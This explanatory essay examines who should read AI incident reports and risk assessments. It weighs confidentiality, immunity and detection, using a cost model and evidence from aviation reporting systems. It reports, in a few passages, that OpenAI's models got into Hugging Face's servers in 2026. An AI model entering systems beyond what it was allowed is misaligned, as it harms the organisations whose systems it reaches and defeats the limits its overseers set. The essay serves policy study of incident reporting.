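# Who Should See AI Incident Reports, and What Secrecy Costs or Buys

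## What AI incident reports and risk assessments are, and who might read them

An AI incident report is an account of a harmful or dangerous event involving an AI system, written for someone outside the team that ran it. Several governments now require such reports from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Suppose one of these companies finds that a model it was testing has got into another company's servers. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI's models did this at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Once the incident report is written, someone must decide who gets it. The company whose servers the model entered will want it, and so will regulators, other developers with similar models, researchers, lawyers and journalists. The developer may be willing to share more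 with one of these readers than with all of them.

That is where the dispute over secrecy starts. A promise to keep reports within a small group may be worth making if it brings in more reports and franker ones, even though it keeps them from people who could have acted on them or held the company to account.

### The two documents

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, lists in detail what an incident report should contain. Developers who sign the code agree to report when the incident began and ended, what harm it did and to whom, the chain of events, which model was involved and what material shows the model's role. They also report what they have done in response and what they think the authorities should do. A root-cause analysis, covering the inputs and outputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that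 failed, can wait for a later version. The first version is due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm (five for a serious cybersecurity breach). Updates follow at least every four weeks while the incident is open, and the final version is due within 60 days of its resolution. A reader who gets only the first version may therefore not learn the cause.

California requires much less. The state's statute, in the copy on the legal site Counsel Stack, says its reporting channel must cover four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a reportable "critical safety incident", a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer could probably fit that on a page. The debate over who can read a California report may therefore concern only a few paragraphs, while the company keeps the logs an outside investigator would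 want.

Some reports concern a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) places near misses on a scale of how close a danger has come to causing harm. The scale begins with a hazard, such as a dangerous capability in a model. A hazardous situation arises when the model is released into a setting where it can use that capability. A near miss occurs if something then goes wrong without causing harm, as when a model makes a political deepfake and social media platforms take it down before it spreads. The scale ends with an event that causes harm.

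Near misses matter because there are usually so many of them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Nobody has shown that AI incidents have a similar ratio. Official definitions also disagree on whether to count near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI Incident Database, which relies on reports from volunteers, includes near harm, while the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm to have happened.

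The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, would mostly keep near misses out of formal reporting. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends sharing them voluntarily, arguing that broad mandates would bury the serious cases and discourage companies from volunteering early warnings. That worry is reasonable, but a mandate would bind the Forum's own members, and the sharing scheme it has piloted so far runs among them. Under this plan, a government might never see near misses, which are the most common kind of warning.

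A risk assessment is a developer's analysis of what harm a model could do and how well its safeguards would prevent it. Developers write one whether or not anything has gone wrong. Under the European code, a developer carries out a full assessment before putting a model on the market. The developer identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The European Commission's AI Office gets the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The public gets a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

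The difference in timing changes what secrecy can achieve. A developer can keep quiet about a near miss that nobody outside noticed, so a promise of confidentiality might lead to a report that would otherwise not exist. An assessment due on a known date is much harder to skip, so secrecy can mainly affect how frank it is. An assessment may also describe weaknesses that haven't been fixed, which gives the developer a better reason to limit who reads it. The two documents are most useful together, because someone who has both can check whether the developer foresaw the accident and whether the safeguard it relied on worked.

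### From the employee to the reader

A report begins when a person or an automatic monitor notices a problem. Monitors catch a lot, but Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of them. The warning then has to get through the company, where it can stall. An internal team at OpenAI saw worrying signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and no rule about who may read government files would have helped with that.

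If a company investigates an incident, the first outsiders to read about it are usually people the company has chosen, such as its lawyers and forensic consultants. OpenAI (2026), for example, named the security firm CrowdStrike and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research.

The next reader is the body that receives the reports, and people may be less willing to report to a body that can punish them. When the US Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers in the 1970s, it realized that they would not trust their regulator with their mistakes, so it asked NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to run the system. In California, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives AI incident reports. According to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, one portal takes both incident reports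 and summaries of certain risk assessments, and members of the public can also report incidents there. An organization harmed by an AI system may therefore file a report as well as want to read one.

The body that receives a report can pass it on in two ways. Wei and Heim use "sharing" for giving information to other trusted parties and "disclosure" for releasing it to the public or to the people affected.

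The regulator reads a report to decide whether to intervene and perhaps whether to impose a penalty. Other agencies may see it too. The US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, in GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, gives the receiving agency 24 hours to make a company's report available to the agencies responsible for the relevant sector. Law enforcement can also seek information directly from the company, as Alabama's attorney general did by subpoenaing OpenAI.

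Rival developers may have the most immediate technical use for a report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a trick that defeats one company's model often works on another's, and suggests letting agencies pass anonymized findings to other developers. An aviation case from 1974 shows what can happen when a warning isn't shared between companies. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* recounts how a United Airlines crew descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport, narrowly missed a mountain and told their company, which warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake at the same place, and everyone on board died. But rivals also have the most to gain commercially from a competitor's technical details.

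An affected organization has a narrower need, which is to learn quickly which of its systems the model accessed, what the model took, and which passwords and keys to replace. It may not know whom to ask.

Researchers want enough detail to test the company's explanation, but they may get only some of that detail. For example, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine a single week of events, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Courts see documents when one side in a lawsuit demands them, often years later, and use them to assign blame. The public mostly reads what companies and journalists choose to publish. California will add a yearly anonymized report on critical safety incidents, starting by January 1, 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*.

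### Five protections

People tend to say "confidential" for any arrangement that makes reporting safer. There are at least five, and each keeps out different people.

| Protection | What it does | Whom it works against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The receiver knows who reported but may not pass on the name or the report | Everyone outside a set circle | The receiver can still act on what it reads |
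| Anonymity | Hides who reported | Everyone, including the receiver | The contents can circulate, and details may give the reporter away |
| Immunity, or safe harbor | Promises no penalty, or a smaller one, for what a report reveals | The authority that makes the promise | Others can read the report, and may sue |
| Privilege | Keeps a document from being demanded or used as evidence in court | Courts and opposing parties | The same facts can come out through other evidence |
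| Public-records exemption | Lets a government office refuse requests for a document | Journalists, competitors and anyone else who files a request | The office may still share it with other agencies |

The American aviation system combines several of these. NASA receives each report with a name on it, keeps the name confidential, and later de-identifies the report by removing details that would show who reported or which company was involved. Wei and Heim put anonymous and de-identified reports in one category, but the difference matters in practice because a receiver who knows the name at first can call the reporter and ask questions. The regulator, the FAA, separately grants limited immunity. The protections do not cover crimes, intentional unsafe acts or events that the law defines as accidents. A model's actual break-in at another company looks more like an accident than a near miss,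 so a faithful copy of the aviation system might not cover it.

The US cyber incident law combines its protections differently. Title 6 exempts companies' reports from federal and state public-records requests. Filing a report doesn't waive any privilege the company already has, though it creates no new privilege. A separate provision restricts the use of reported information in regulatory actions, much like immunity. The law also requires reports to be shared with other agencies within a day, so a report that is closed to the public can still have many readers in government.

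The European code states that a developer does not admit fault by reporting a serious incident. This may reassure a company's lawyers, but it provides neither secrecy nor immunity.

### Protecting a person and protecting a company

Most of the evidence on confidential reporting comes from individuals such as pilots, nurses and railway workers, whereas the new AI laws mostly bind companies. Applying the findings to companies needs more argument than it usually gets.

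An individual who reports a mistake risks losing a job, a licence or the goodwill of colleagues. Wei and Heim identify fear of being recognised and punished as a main reason individuals stay silent. Companies mainly fear legal liability and competition, so secrecy could well matter to them too. But a company has lawyers to advise it, and it can be fined for not reporting. Wei and Heim found little research on anonymity in systems where companies must report. Most of the mandatory company systems they reviewed either name the company publicly or share its name only with a trusted group.

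Hiding a company's identity is also harder than hiding a pilot's. The country has a great many pilots, but the chairs who led the drafting of the European code's safety chapter assumed that its obligations would apply to about 5 to 15 developers. If a report of a serious incident at one of them left out the company's name but kept the date and the type of model, an informed reader would probably guess which company it was. Removing enough detail to prevent that could make the report useless to other engineers.

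Employees who report problems and the companies they work for sometimes need protection from each other. Keeping a company's report from the public does not protect the employee who raised the alarm, and it may spare her employer questions about why nobody listened. Bommasani and colleagues note that many whistleblower laws cover only reports of lawbreaking, so someone who reveals that a developer ignored its own safety policy may not be protected. Wei and Heim cite evidence that fear of exposure affects reporting inside an organization when the law makes the employer pass reports on with names attached, so a mandate on companies can leave them knowing less about their own failures.

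### Many reports, frank reports and good behavior

A government might want three things from a reporting system. The first is many reports, so that it can spot patterns. The second is candor, meaning reports that state fully what went wrong, including the reporter's own mistakes. The third is for developers to take more care because they know someone will read about their failures.

These don't always occur together. A rising number of reports can mean that people trust the system more or that more is going wrong, and readers can't tell which from the count alone. NASA itself warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of all the events that occur.

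The law can more easily make companies file documents than make them candid. Wei and Heim report that when the US road-safety regulator was unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers gave misleading answers and denied that the defects existed or affected safety. One of them later recalled its cars for the same fault the regulator had identified.

Pressure to behave well depends on consequences, but fear of consequences discourages people from reporting. Wei and Heim distinguish two purposes of reporting, learning and accountability, and find that systems serving both are rare, since few people will volunteer their errors to an office that may fine them. They suggest building separate systems, as aviation has done. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of workers, while airlines must report certain accidents. A frontier developer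 under a reporting mandate is in the airline's position. A finding that pilots write more freely to NASA is relevant to how candid such a company would be, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the company would take equal care if nobody outside government could read its report.

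## How confidentiality changes a company's choice to report

A promise of confidentiality can lead a company to report an incident it would otherwise hide, but it can also give the company less reason to prevent the next one. Simple arithmetic shows how both can happen.

When a frontier developer finds that one of its models has done something dangerous and nobody outside the company knows yet, silence costs the company money only if the incident comes out anyway. If the probability of that is *p* and the resulting loss from lawsuits, lost customers and any fine for concealment is *P*, the expected cost of silence is *pP*.

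Reporting has a handling cost *r*, mostly the time of the staff and lawyers who write the report and answer questions about it. There is also a chance *q* that the report reaches the public or someone who wants to sue, in which case the company loses *D*. *D* is probably smaller than *P*, since a company that came forward has no cover-up to explain. Finally, the company may gain something by reporting, such as technical help or goodwill from the regulator. Call that *b*. The company reports if

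*pP* > *r* + *qD* − *b*

### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities for a frontier developer. In millions of dollars, let *P* be 50, *D* 20, *r* 0.1 and *b* 0.5, and let *p* be 0.1. Silence then costs 5. If a report has an even chance of getting out (*q* = 0.5), reporting costs 0.1 + 10 − 0.5 = 9.6, so the company stays silent. If confidentiality cuts *q* to 0.05, reporting costs 0.6 and the company reports. Reporting costs less than silence whenever *q* is below 0.27, so on these numbers confidentiality can be far from perfect and still lead the company to report.

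If the report is not confidential, *q* is 0.5 again. If *p* also rises to 0.25, silence costs the company 12.5 and reporting still costs 9.6, so the company reports. Better detection can therefore substitute for confidentiality. A government could raise *p* by inspecting companies, protecting employees who speak up, or helping possible victims notice intrusions. With these numbers, it would need to raise *p* above about 0.19.

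A bigger fine for concealment, which raises *P*, also works in principle. But *P* would have to rise from 50 to more than 96 if *p* is 0.1, and if *p* is 0.01, to more than 960, which many companies couldn't pay. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) describes the same limit in a model of British hospitals. Managers in the model multiply their legal liability for dismissing a warning by the chance of exposure, so liability has little effect where exposure is unlikely.

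This calculation makes better detection look more effective than it is, because *q* covers only leaks of the report, and an incident can also come out some other way after the company has reported it. If that would also cost the company 20, reporting costs about 2.5 in the confidential case, still well below the 5 for silence. With better detection, reporting costs 12.1 and silence 12.5, so the company gains very little by reporting. Detection can comfortably replace secrecy only if coming forward greatly reduces the company's loss. A fine for concealment helps by widening the gap between *D* and *P*.

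### What confidentiality does to prevention

The company's incentive to prevent incidents depends on what each incident ends up costing it.

| Arrangement | Cost of silence | Cost of reporting | Company's choice | What each incident costs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidentiality (*p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.5) | 5 | 9.6 | Silence | 5 |
| Confidentiality (*p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.05) | 5 | 0.6 | Report | 0.6 |
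| Better detection (*p* = 0.25, *q* = 0.5) | 12.5 | 9.6 | Report | 9.6 |
| Confidentiality plus a penalty of 4 | 5 | 4.6 | Report | 4.6 |

The company would buy a safeguard that costs 2 and prevents one such incident if the incident would cost it 5, but not if it would cost 0.6. (These figures leave out any direct damage to the company from the incident, which it bears under every arrangement.) So confidentiality gets the government a report of an accident that the company would otherwise have paid to avoid. How much companies actually cut back on care when publicity falls is an empirical question.

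In the last row, the regulator keeps the report confidential but still penalizes the company for the incident. If the penalty is below 4.4, reporting costs the company less than staying silent. With a penalty of 4, the company both reports and buys the safeguard.

The general version of this argument comes from *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994). In its basic model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act, and an authority examines some of them at random and fines those it catches. The paper then adds the option to confess, pay a smaller but certain fine, and skip the examination. Suppose the authority sets the fine for confessing equal to the expected fine for silence, so that a one-in-ten chance of paying 50 becomes a certain 5. Everyone who commits the act now confesses. The same people commit it as before, because they pay the same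 on average, and the authority no longer spends money examining those who have confessed.

The penalty reduction for self-reporting should therefore be larger when the authority is less likely to discover the incident on its own. A developer that reports before anyone suspects a problem should get a larger reduction than one that reports after journalists have started asking questions.

The basic result assumes that the authority sets the fines and the chance of examination, that people know both, that examinations always uncover the truth, and that people care only about average losses. It also assumes that collecting fines and processing confessions cost nothing. Kaplow and Shavell relax several of these assumptions. Self-reporting is still better if examinations make mistakes, and it has an extra advantage if people dislike risk, since confessing replaces a gamble with a known fine. Handling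 costs can reverse the result. With a one-in-ten chance of examination, self-reporting is better only if processing a confession costs the authority less than a ninth of what an examination costs.

Two features of the model fit AI incidents poorly. First, the authority controls every penalty for confessing, whereas a developer that reports an incident may also lose customers or face a lawsuit. (One could defend confidentiality as a way to restore the regulator's control over these consequences.) Second, the main saving comes from not examining people who confess, whereas a regulator that receives a report of a dangerous AI incident will often want to investigate it closely. The paper mentions the value of early warning, the main argument for AI incident reporting, only in a footnote about toxic spills.

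The penalty of 4 has another problem. Kaplow and Shavell note that some people stay silent because they know they are unusually unlikely to get caught. Suppose a company puts its own chance of being caught, *p*, at 0.02, so that silence costs it 1. It would report if reporting cost 0.6, but not if it cost 4.6. The penalty that restores the incentive to take care therefore deters companies from reporting the best-hidden incidents, which may be the ones a regulator most needs to hear about. Only better detection improves both reporting and care, but raising *p* takes money and access that a regulator may not have.

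### Whether the reports are frank

Confidentiality can also affect what a company puts in its report. Suppose the company will report, but is unsure whether to mention that an engineer had warned about the fault. If the report gets out, that detail will add 8 to the company's loss. Including it adds 4 to the expected loss when *q*, the chance that the report gets out, is 0.5, and 0.4 when *q* is 0.05. Suppose also that the regulator has a one-in-ten chance of spotting the omission and would impose a penalty of 10, so leaving the warning out adds 1 to the expected loss. The company therefore includes the warning when confidentiality keeps *q* at 0.05, and leaves it out when *q* is 0.5.

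But this works only because confidentiality keeps the report from the readers the company fears. If the regulator would fine the company 6 for ignoring the engineer, the company omits the warning even from a confidential report. To write frankly, it would need some immunity, like the kind pilots get in aviation.

A company can also describe a serious incident as a minor one. In an extended version of their model, Kaplow and Shavell let people choose which of several harmful acts to admit. Under the best scheme, the authority most often examines people who admit nothing, less often examines those who admit something minor, and never examines those who admit the worst act. For AI, this suggests spot checks on companies that report nothing and on reports that seem minor, in addition to any investigation the alarming reports need.

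Researchers have tested many times in surveys whether a promise of confidentiality makes people more forthcoming. Singer, Von Thurn and Miller (1995), in *Confidentiality assurances and response*, pooled the experiments and found no general improvement in response from stronger promises, but a "small but statistically significant" one when the questions were sensitive. However, *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires* describes a trial with 25,000 participants in which an assurance of confidentiality raised the odds of a reply by a third. If half the people would have replied without the promise, about 57% would reply with it. The trial did not measure how honest the replies were.

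Promises of confidentiality can also backfire. Mayer (2002), in *Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau*, describes three experiments from 1992 in which more elaborate assurances made people less willing to take part in surveys on harmless subjects, apparently because the assurances led them to expect unpleasant questions. People must also believe the promise. In a 1984 survey that Mayer cites, most respondents thought that a promise of confidentiality would encourage cooperation, but 44% of those who disagreed said it was because nobody could guarantee confidentiality. In a 1996 test of wording on census forms, different confidentiality assurances had no effect on completion, while a statement that the law required a response raised it significantly. This fits the model, in which a penalty for not reporting can substitute for secrecy, but a completed census form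 is weak evidence that the answers were candid.

Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, came closer to measuring candor. They sent 324 American veterans a questionnaire covering topics such as sexual abuse, combat and mental health, and randomly assigned each man to one of three levels of privacy. Response rates were 56% at the least private level and 62% at the fully anonymous one, a difference that could easily be chance. Doubling the payment from $10 to $20 raised the rate from 53% to 68%. Between 14% and 33% of respondents disclosed sexual abuse, with the highest share at the middle level of privacy. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that privacy conditions may change who replies more than how honestly they reply. The trial was small and designed mainly to test the payments, so it can't rule out a modest benefit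 from privacy.

Anonymity may even make people careless. In a 2012 paper summarized in The Psychologist, Lelkes and colleagues warned researchers not to assume that anonymous participants give better answers, since students in particular may treat anonymity as permission to make less effort. They added that the problem might not arise in face-to-face interviews with a promise of confidentiality, which would favor confidentiality over anonymity.

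Survey experiments suggest that promising confidentiality modestly increases response when questions are sensitive. That is the most relevant finding here, because almost everything in an AI incident report is sensitive. The increase could be larger for a company. Survey respondents usually have little to lose, whereas a developer's lawyers may believe a single paragraph could cost the company millions of dollars, and they can check whether the promise is legally binding. But lawyers also know how to write a report that is accurate and uninformative. The survey experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

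The best arrangement for candor may also lie somewhere between secrecy and full disclosure. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) models a panel of experts who sign their reports and have conflicts of interest. An auditor can publish each expert's conflict, publish nothing about conflicts, or publish only how many experts lean each way. In a large panel where nearly everyone follows their own interest, the reputational reward for following the evidence instead is four times as large when the auditor publishes nothing as when it publishes each conflict, and five times as large when it publishes only the count. These ratios don't carry over to companies, because the model covers individuals with reputations for skill, whose reports are always public. The result is still a reason to ask which particular facts a regulator should withhold.

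### One company pays and the others learn

So far *b* has included only what the reporting company gains, but other developers may gain much more. Suppose ten developers have similar models, and each report is worth 1 to every other developer because it reveals a weakness they can fix. Without confidentiality, reporting leaves the company 4.6 worse off than silence (a loss of 9.6 instead of 5) but is worth 9 in total to the other developers. The group would be better off by 4.4, but the company doesn't report because it would bear the loss itself.

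If each of the ten companies had one incident and reported it, each would lose 9.6 and gain 9 from the others' reports, for a net loss of 0.6. If they all kept quiet, each would lose 5. But each company loses 4.6 less by staying silent, whatever the others do. This is a standard collective action problem, and goodwill alone is unlikely to solve it among companies that compete this hard.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended that developers share more information about incidents, partly through collaborative channels. One such channel would be a club whose members see each other's reports only if they contribute their own. If each report a company files earns it one from every other member, *b* rises by 9 and reporting costs 0.6, just as if everyone had reported. But the club has to know when a member is withholding a report, which again depends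 on detection. The club also doesn't help anyone outside it, such as an organization whose servers a member's model has entered.

A legal mandate can solve the same problem by penalizing every developer that fails to report. Confidentiality helps by making a report less damaging to the company that files it, but if the regulator may not share even the technical lesson, the other nine developers gain nothing unless the regulator itself acts on the report. The TWA crew at Dulles needed to know about the approach, but not which United pilots had made the mistake. A rule that protects the reporter's identity and lets the regulator circulate the hazard would preserve most of the benefit to the other nine developers, provided the hazard doesn't itself identify the company.

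### What the model leaves out

In the model, a company is one person who knows about the incident and calmly weighs the options. In Ercole's hospital model, much depends on the colleagues of the person who raises the alarm. Backing a warning means giving evidence, which invites questions about one's own conduct, so colleagues who privately believe the warning may keep quiet. Protecting the whistleblower's job can then produce more warnings without leading managers to uphold more of them. Ercole also shows why managers who expect to move on soon care less about a loss that may arrive years later, so the *P* a manager considers can be much smaller than the company's. One proposed remedy is an amnesty for colleagues who come forward. Another is to publish the outcomes of reports under each hospital trust's name, which runs against the usual case for secrecy. This is theory about hospitals, but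 an AI lab could have the same problem, in which case the warning may never reach whoever decides about reporting.

Culture can also lead some companies to report because their staff think it is right, even when the company expects to lose more than it gains by reporting. Promising these companies confidentiality does little to increase reporting, and it may still reduce the outside pressure on them to take care.

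Staff who leak change *p* directly. If 25 people know about an incident and each has an independent 1% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that it gets out is about 22%. That is high enough that the company in the example would report even without confidentiality. A company might respond by telling fewer of its own people, which would make a leak less likely but also slow the repair.

Companies can also be unsure what counts as an incident, especially with near misses. A company that expects to win an argument that an event didn't count will give less weight to the fine for not reporting it. Sometimes a company doesn't realize it has anything to report. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that doesn't know a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. An AI developer could similarly file a model's odd behavior as an ordinary software bug. A clearer definition, with examples,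 would prevent more of these mistakes than any promise of secrecy.

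## Evidence from aviation, rail and nuclear power that confidentiality brings in reports

Pilots have been sending the US government confidential accounts of their own mistakes since 1976, so aviation offers the longest test of whether secrecy brings in reports. But almost everyone who promised pilots and air traffic controllers secrecy also promised not to punish them. That makes it hard to separate the effects of the two promises, and the promise not to punish may have done more to bring in reports.

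### How a pilot's report reaches the public

According to FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency opened its own voluntary reporting program in April 1975, five months after the TWA crash near Dulles, but by August it had signed an agreement for NASA to receive and analyze the reports so that pilots wouldn't have to confess to their regulator. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976. Independence from the regulator helped win pilots over, but *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* also gives much of the credit to a committee of aviation groups that helped develop the program and then promoted it to their members.

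A pilot who has strayed into the wrong airspace, for example, describes what happened on a form, online or on paper, which has a strip for the pilot's name and contact details. Two analysts read every report within three to five days, according to NASA (2021), and each has at least ten years' experience in a job such as flying or air traffic control. They first look for crimes and accidents, which confidentiality does not cover. NASA leaves the names on these reports and sends those about crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and those about accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board.

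With any other report, once the analysts have no more questions for the pilot, NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. NASA then has no name to hand over, so the confidential report becomes anonymous. The FAA says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

The analysts also remove identifying details, combine reports from different people about the same event, and code the result so others can search for it. The most useful reports go into a public database. Airports appear there as "Airport ZZZ", according to *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. Anyone can read what went wrong, but a passenger can't use the database to find out which airline to avoid. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify the reports.

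If a report describes a hazard that someone needs to fix, NASA sends an alert to the FAA or whoever else can act on it. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Airline and air-taxi pilots sent just over half of the reports. Controllers sent only 266, partly because they have a separate program with its own review committees, described in Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*.

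NASA received 1,464 reports in the first three months and issued 130 alerts, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. By 1997 it was getting about 32,000 reports a year, as *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) records. It now generally gets more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in all.

This growth is weak evidence about the effect of confidentiality, because NASA has promised confidentiality from the start. Other things changed, including the amount of flying and the ease of filing. Airlines also began forwarding reports from their own programs, and by September 2010 NASA counted 149 such programs at 59 carriers. Nobody knows how many reportable events pilots keep to themselves, so we can't tell whether the share they report has risen. The first three months are better evidence, because people filed reports as soon as they could send them to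 someone other than the FAA, although they also got a waiver of punishment.

### What the immunity is worth to a pilot

The FAA has agreed not to use an ASRS report against the person who wrote it. That still leaves the possibility that it learns of the violation some other way, such as from a controller. In that case it can formally find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate, provided that:

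- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot can prove that he or she filed a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she should have known about it.

The returned strip is that proof.

So the immunity works like insurance, protecting a pilot only if the FAA learns of the violation from someone else. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a suspension would cost her $20,000 in lost pay. If she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the FAA will pursue her, filing a report saves her $4,000 on average for perhaps an hour's work. If she thinks the chance is one in a thousand, it saves her $20. In the previous section's model, better detection could substitute for confidentiality, but here the immunity gets most of its value from detection.

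In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes filing a report with NASA after he clipped the corner of restricted airspace. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction, and he thought he had permission to enter. He says he reported it because NASA offered "a credible place to tell the truth", and he mentions both the protection of his identity and the immunity. Pilots who report probably often value both, which makes the effect of confidentiality hard to separate from that of immunity.

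One comparison suggests that fear of punishment matters more than who receives the report. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Many of these reports go to the same regulator that pilots were said to be too afraid to report to. But pilots are rarely blamed for these collisions, and a collision may leave marks that someone else will notice, so they have little to gain by not reporting it.

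People in the industry also seem to have thought the immunity was essential. When the FAA proposed changes to the program in 1979, critics argued that removing immunity would reduce safety and leave everyone ignorant of hazards again.

### Denmark's reform

Denmark comes closer to an experiment, because reporting changed abruptly on a known date. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who led incident investigation at Naviair, the company that employs all Danish air traffic controllers, described the change in a paper for Hayhurst and Holloway's *Second Workshop on the Investigation and Reporting of Incidents and Accidents* (2003). Controllers already had to report losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. But the authorities had prosecuted controllers for such errors, with penalties that included fines and license suspensions. In 2000 the head of the controllers'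 association said on national television that her members were keeping quiet because they feared punishment and exposure.

Parliament responded by unanimously passing a law in May 2001. The new system opened on August 15, and Naviair received 20 reports in the first 24 hours. Reports rose from 15 in the previous year to 980 in the system's first year. People usually quote this increase, but it is the least informative of the three available comparisons. The third row of the table comes from the Danish government's own account, *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003).

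| What the Danes counted | Change | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All reports from controllers | 15 to 980 a year | The new system made many more kinds of event reportable |
| Losses of separation | About 15 to 40–50 a year | Controllers had to report these before and after, but other protections changed too |
| Flight reports from pilots | Up by more than 75% | Reporting became compulsory |

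Nørbjerg himself warns against comparing the 15 and the 980 directly. GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), an influential guide from an international aviation safety network, repeats the comparison without that warning. The increase in reported separation losses is a better measure because it covers the events for which controllers used to be punished, and it is still large, at roughly threefold. Danish controllers may also have made more mistakes in those two years, but it is hard to believe they made three times as many.

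Confidentiality may not explain all of the increase, because other changes made around the same time could also have increased reporting. The law made it an offense to disclose a reporter's identity and exempted the reports from public-records requests. At Naviair, the supervisor on duty puts each report in a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. But the law also introduced fines for failing to report, and it protected controllers from prosecution and discipline if they reported within 72 hours, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Meanwhile, Naviair's management wrote to every controller in support of the system, its investigators held briefings, and it began giving people regular feedback on what it had learned.

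The law also required pilots to report, which may matter more than it seems. A pilot's report about a controller's mistake could not incriminate the controller if the controller had reported the same event. A controller who kept quiet therefore risked being exposed by the pilot, without the protection that came with reporting.

Immunity probably did at least as much as secrecy to bring in reports in Denmark, though their effects are hard to separate. The controllers' association complained about both punishment and exposure, and controllers asked about both at Naviair's briefings. The Danish case therefore supports the package as a whole much better than it supports any one part.

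The reports led to safety improvements. Soon after the system opened, a Scandinavian Airlines jet hit a small plane that had entered a runway in Milan without clearance. Naviair and the regulator looked through the new Danish reports and found 40 cases of aircraft or vehicles wrongly entering a runway. A task force found that some Danish airports also had ambiguous signs and lighting, and the Danes corrected what they could. Before 2001, those 40 reports might not have existed. But the Danes had them before the crash, and only the crash prompted anyone to study them together. A confidential system depends on the few people who can see the files to spot such patterns.

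### Reporting without legal secrecy

Sweden had about as much civilian air traffic as Denmark, and its controllers were filing around 1,000 reports a year without any of these legal protections. Prosecutors could use the reports, and journalists could request them. So the Danish reform raised the number of controllers' reports to roughly the level Sweden had reached through trust.

Swedish controllers had some secrecy in practice, because the aviation authority had persuaded the media to leave the reports alone. In 2000, however, lightning struck an aircraft and a controller misunderstood the pilot's request for priority. A television network obtained the recording and broadcast it as a dangerous failure, which infuriated controllers. Nørbjerg warns that a few such episodes could destroy confidence in a reporting system, but he also says that the Swedish system, which was more than 15 years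 old, came through relatively well. An established system can apparently survive some bad publicity, though a new one might not.

New Zealand offers evidence in the other direction. People there could ask the aviation authority to remove their identity from a mandatory report, and according to GAIN they rarely did. Yet the authority believed that many people still thought twice about reporting, because the law punished carelessness as well as recklessness. It wanted Parliament to change the offense. Offering confidentiality evidently hadn't removed the fear of punishment. (It is also possible that the people who most wanted secrecy didn't trust the offer and never reported anything.)

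Secrecy can also hinder the investigation. Britain's aviation authority allowed people to report confidentially but told them to accept that this might prevent an effective investigation. It considered such a report better than none. Denmark avoided most of this problem by giving investigators the controller's name, so that they could conduct an interview, while keeping it from nearly everyone else.

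### Airlines, railroads and the European rules

Many US airlines run their own reporting programs under agreements with the pilots' union and the FAA. A pilot who reports a mistake gets limited immunity from discipline, and a committee of company, union and FAA representatives reviews the report. Around 2008, several of these programs, including American Airlines', lapsed because unions and managers could not agree on how far the immunity went.

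The lapses are evidence about immunity rather than confidentiality, so they are not the Danish experiment in reverse. The unions were disputing what the company could do with a report. Even a sharp fall in reports to an airline would be hard to interpret, since its pilots could still write to NASA and keep their protection from the FAA. The lapses do show that pilots' representatives were willing to let a safety program end over the terms of immunity.

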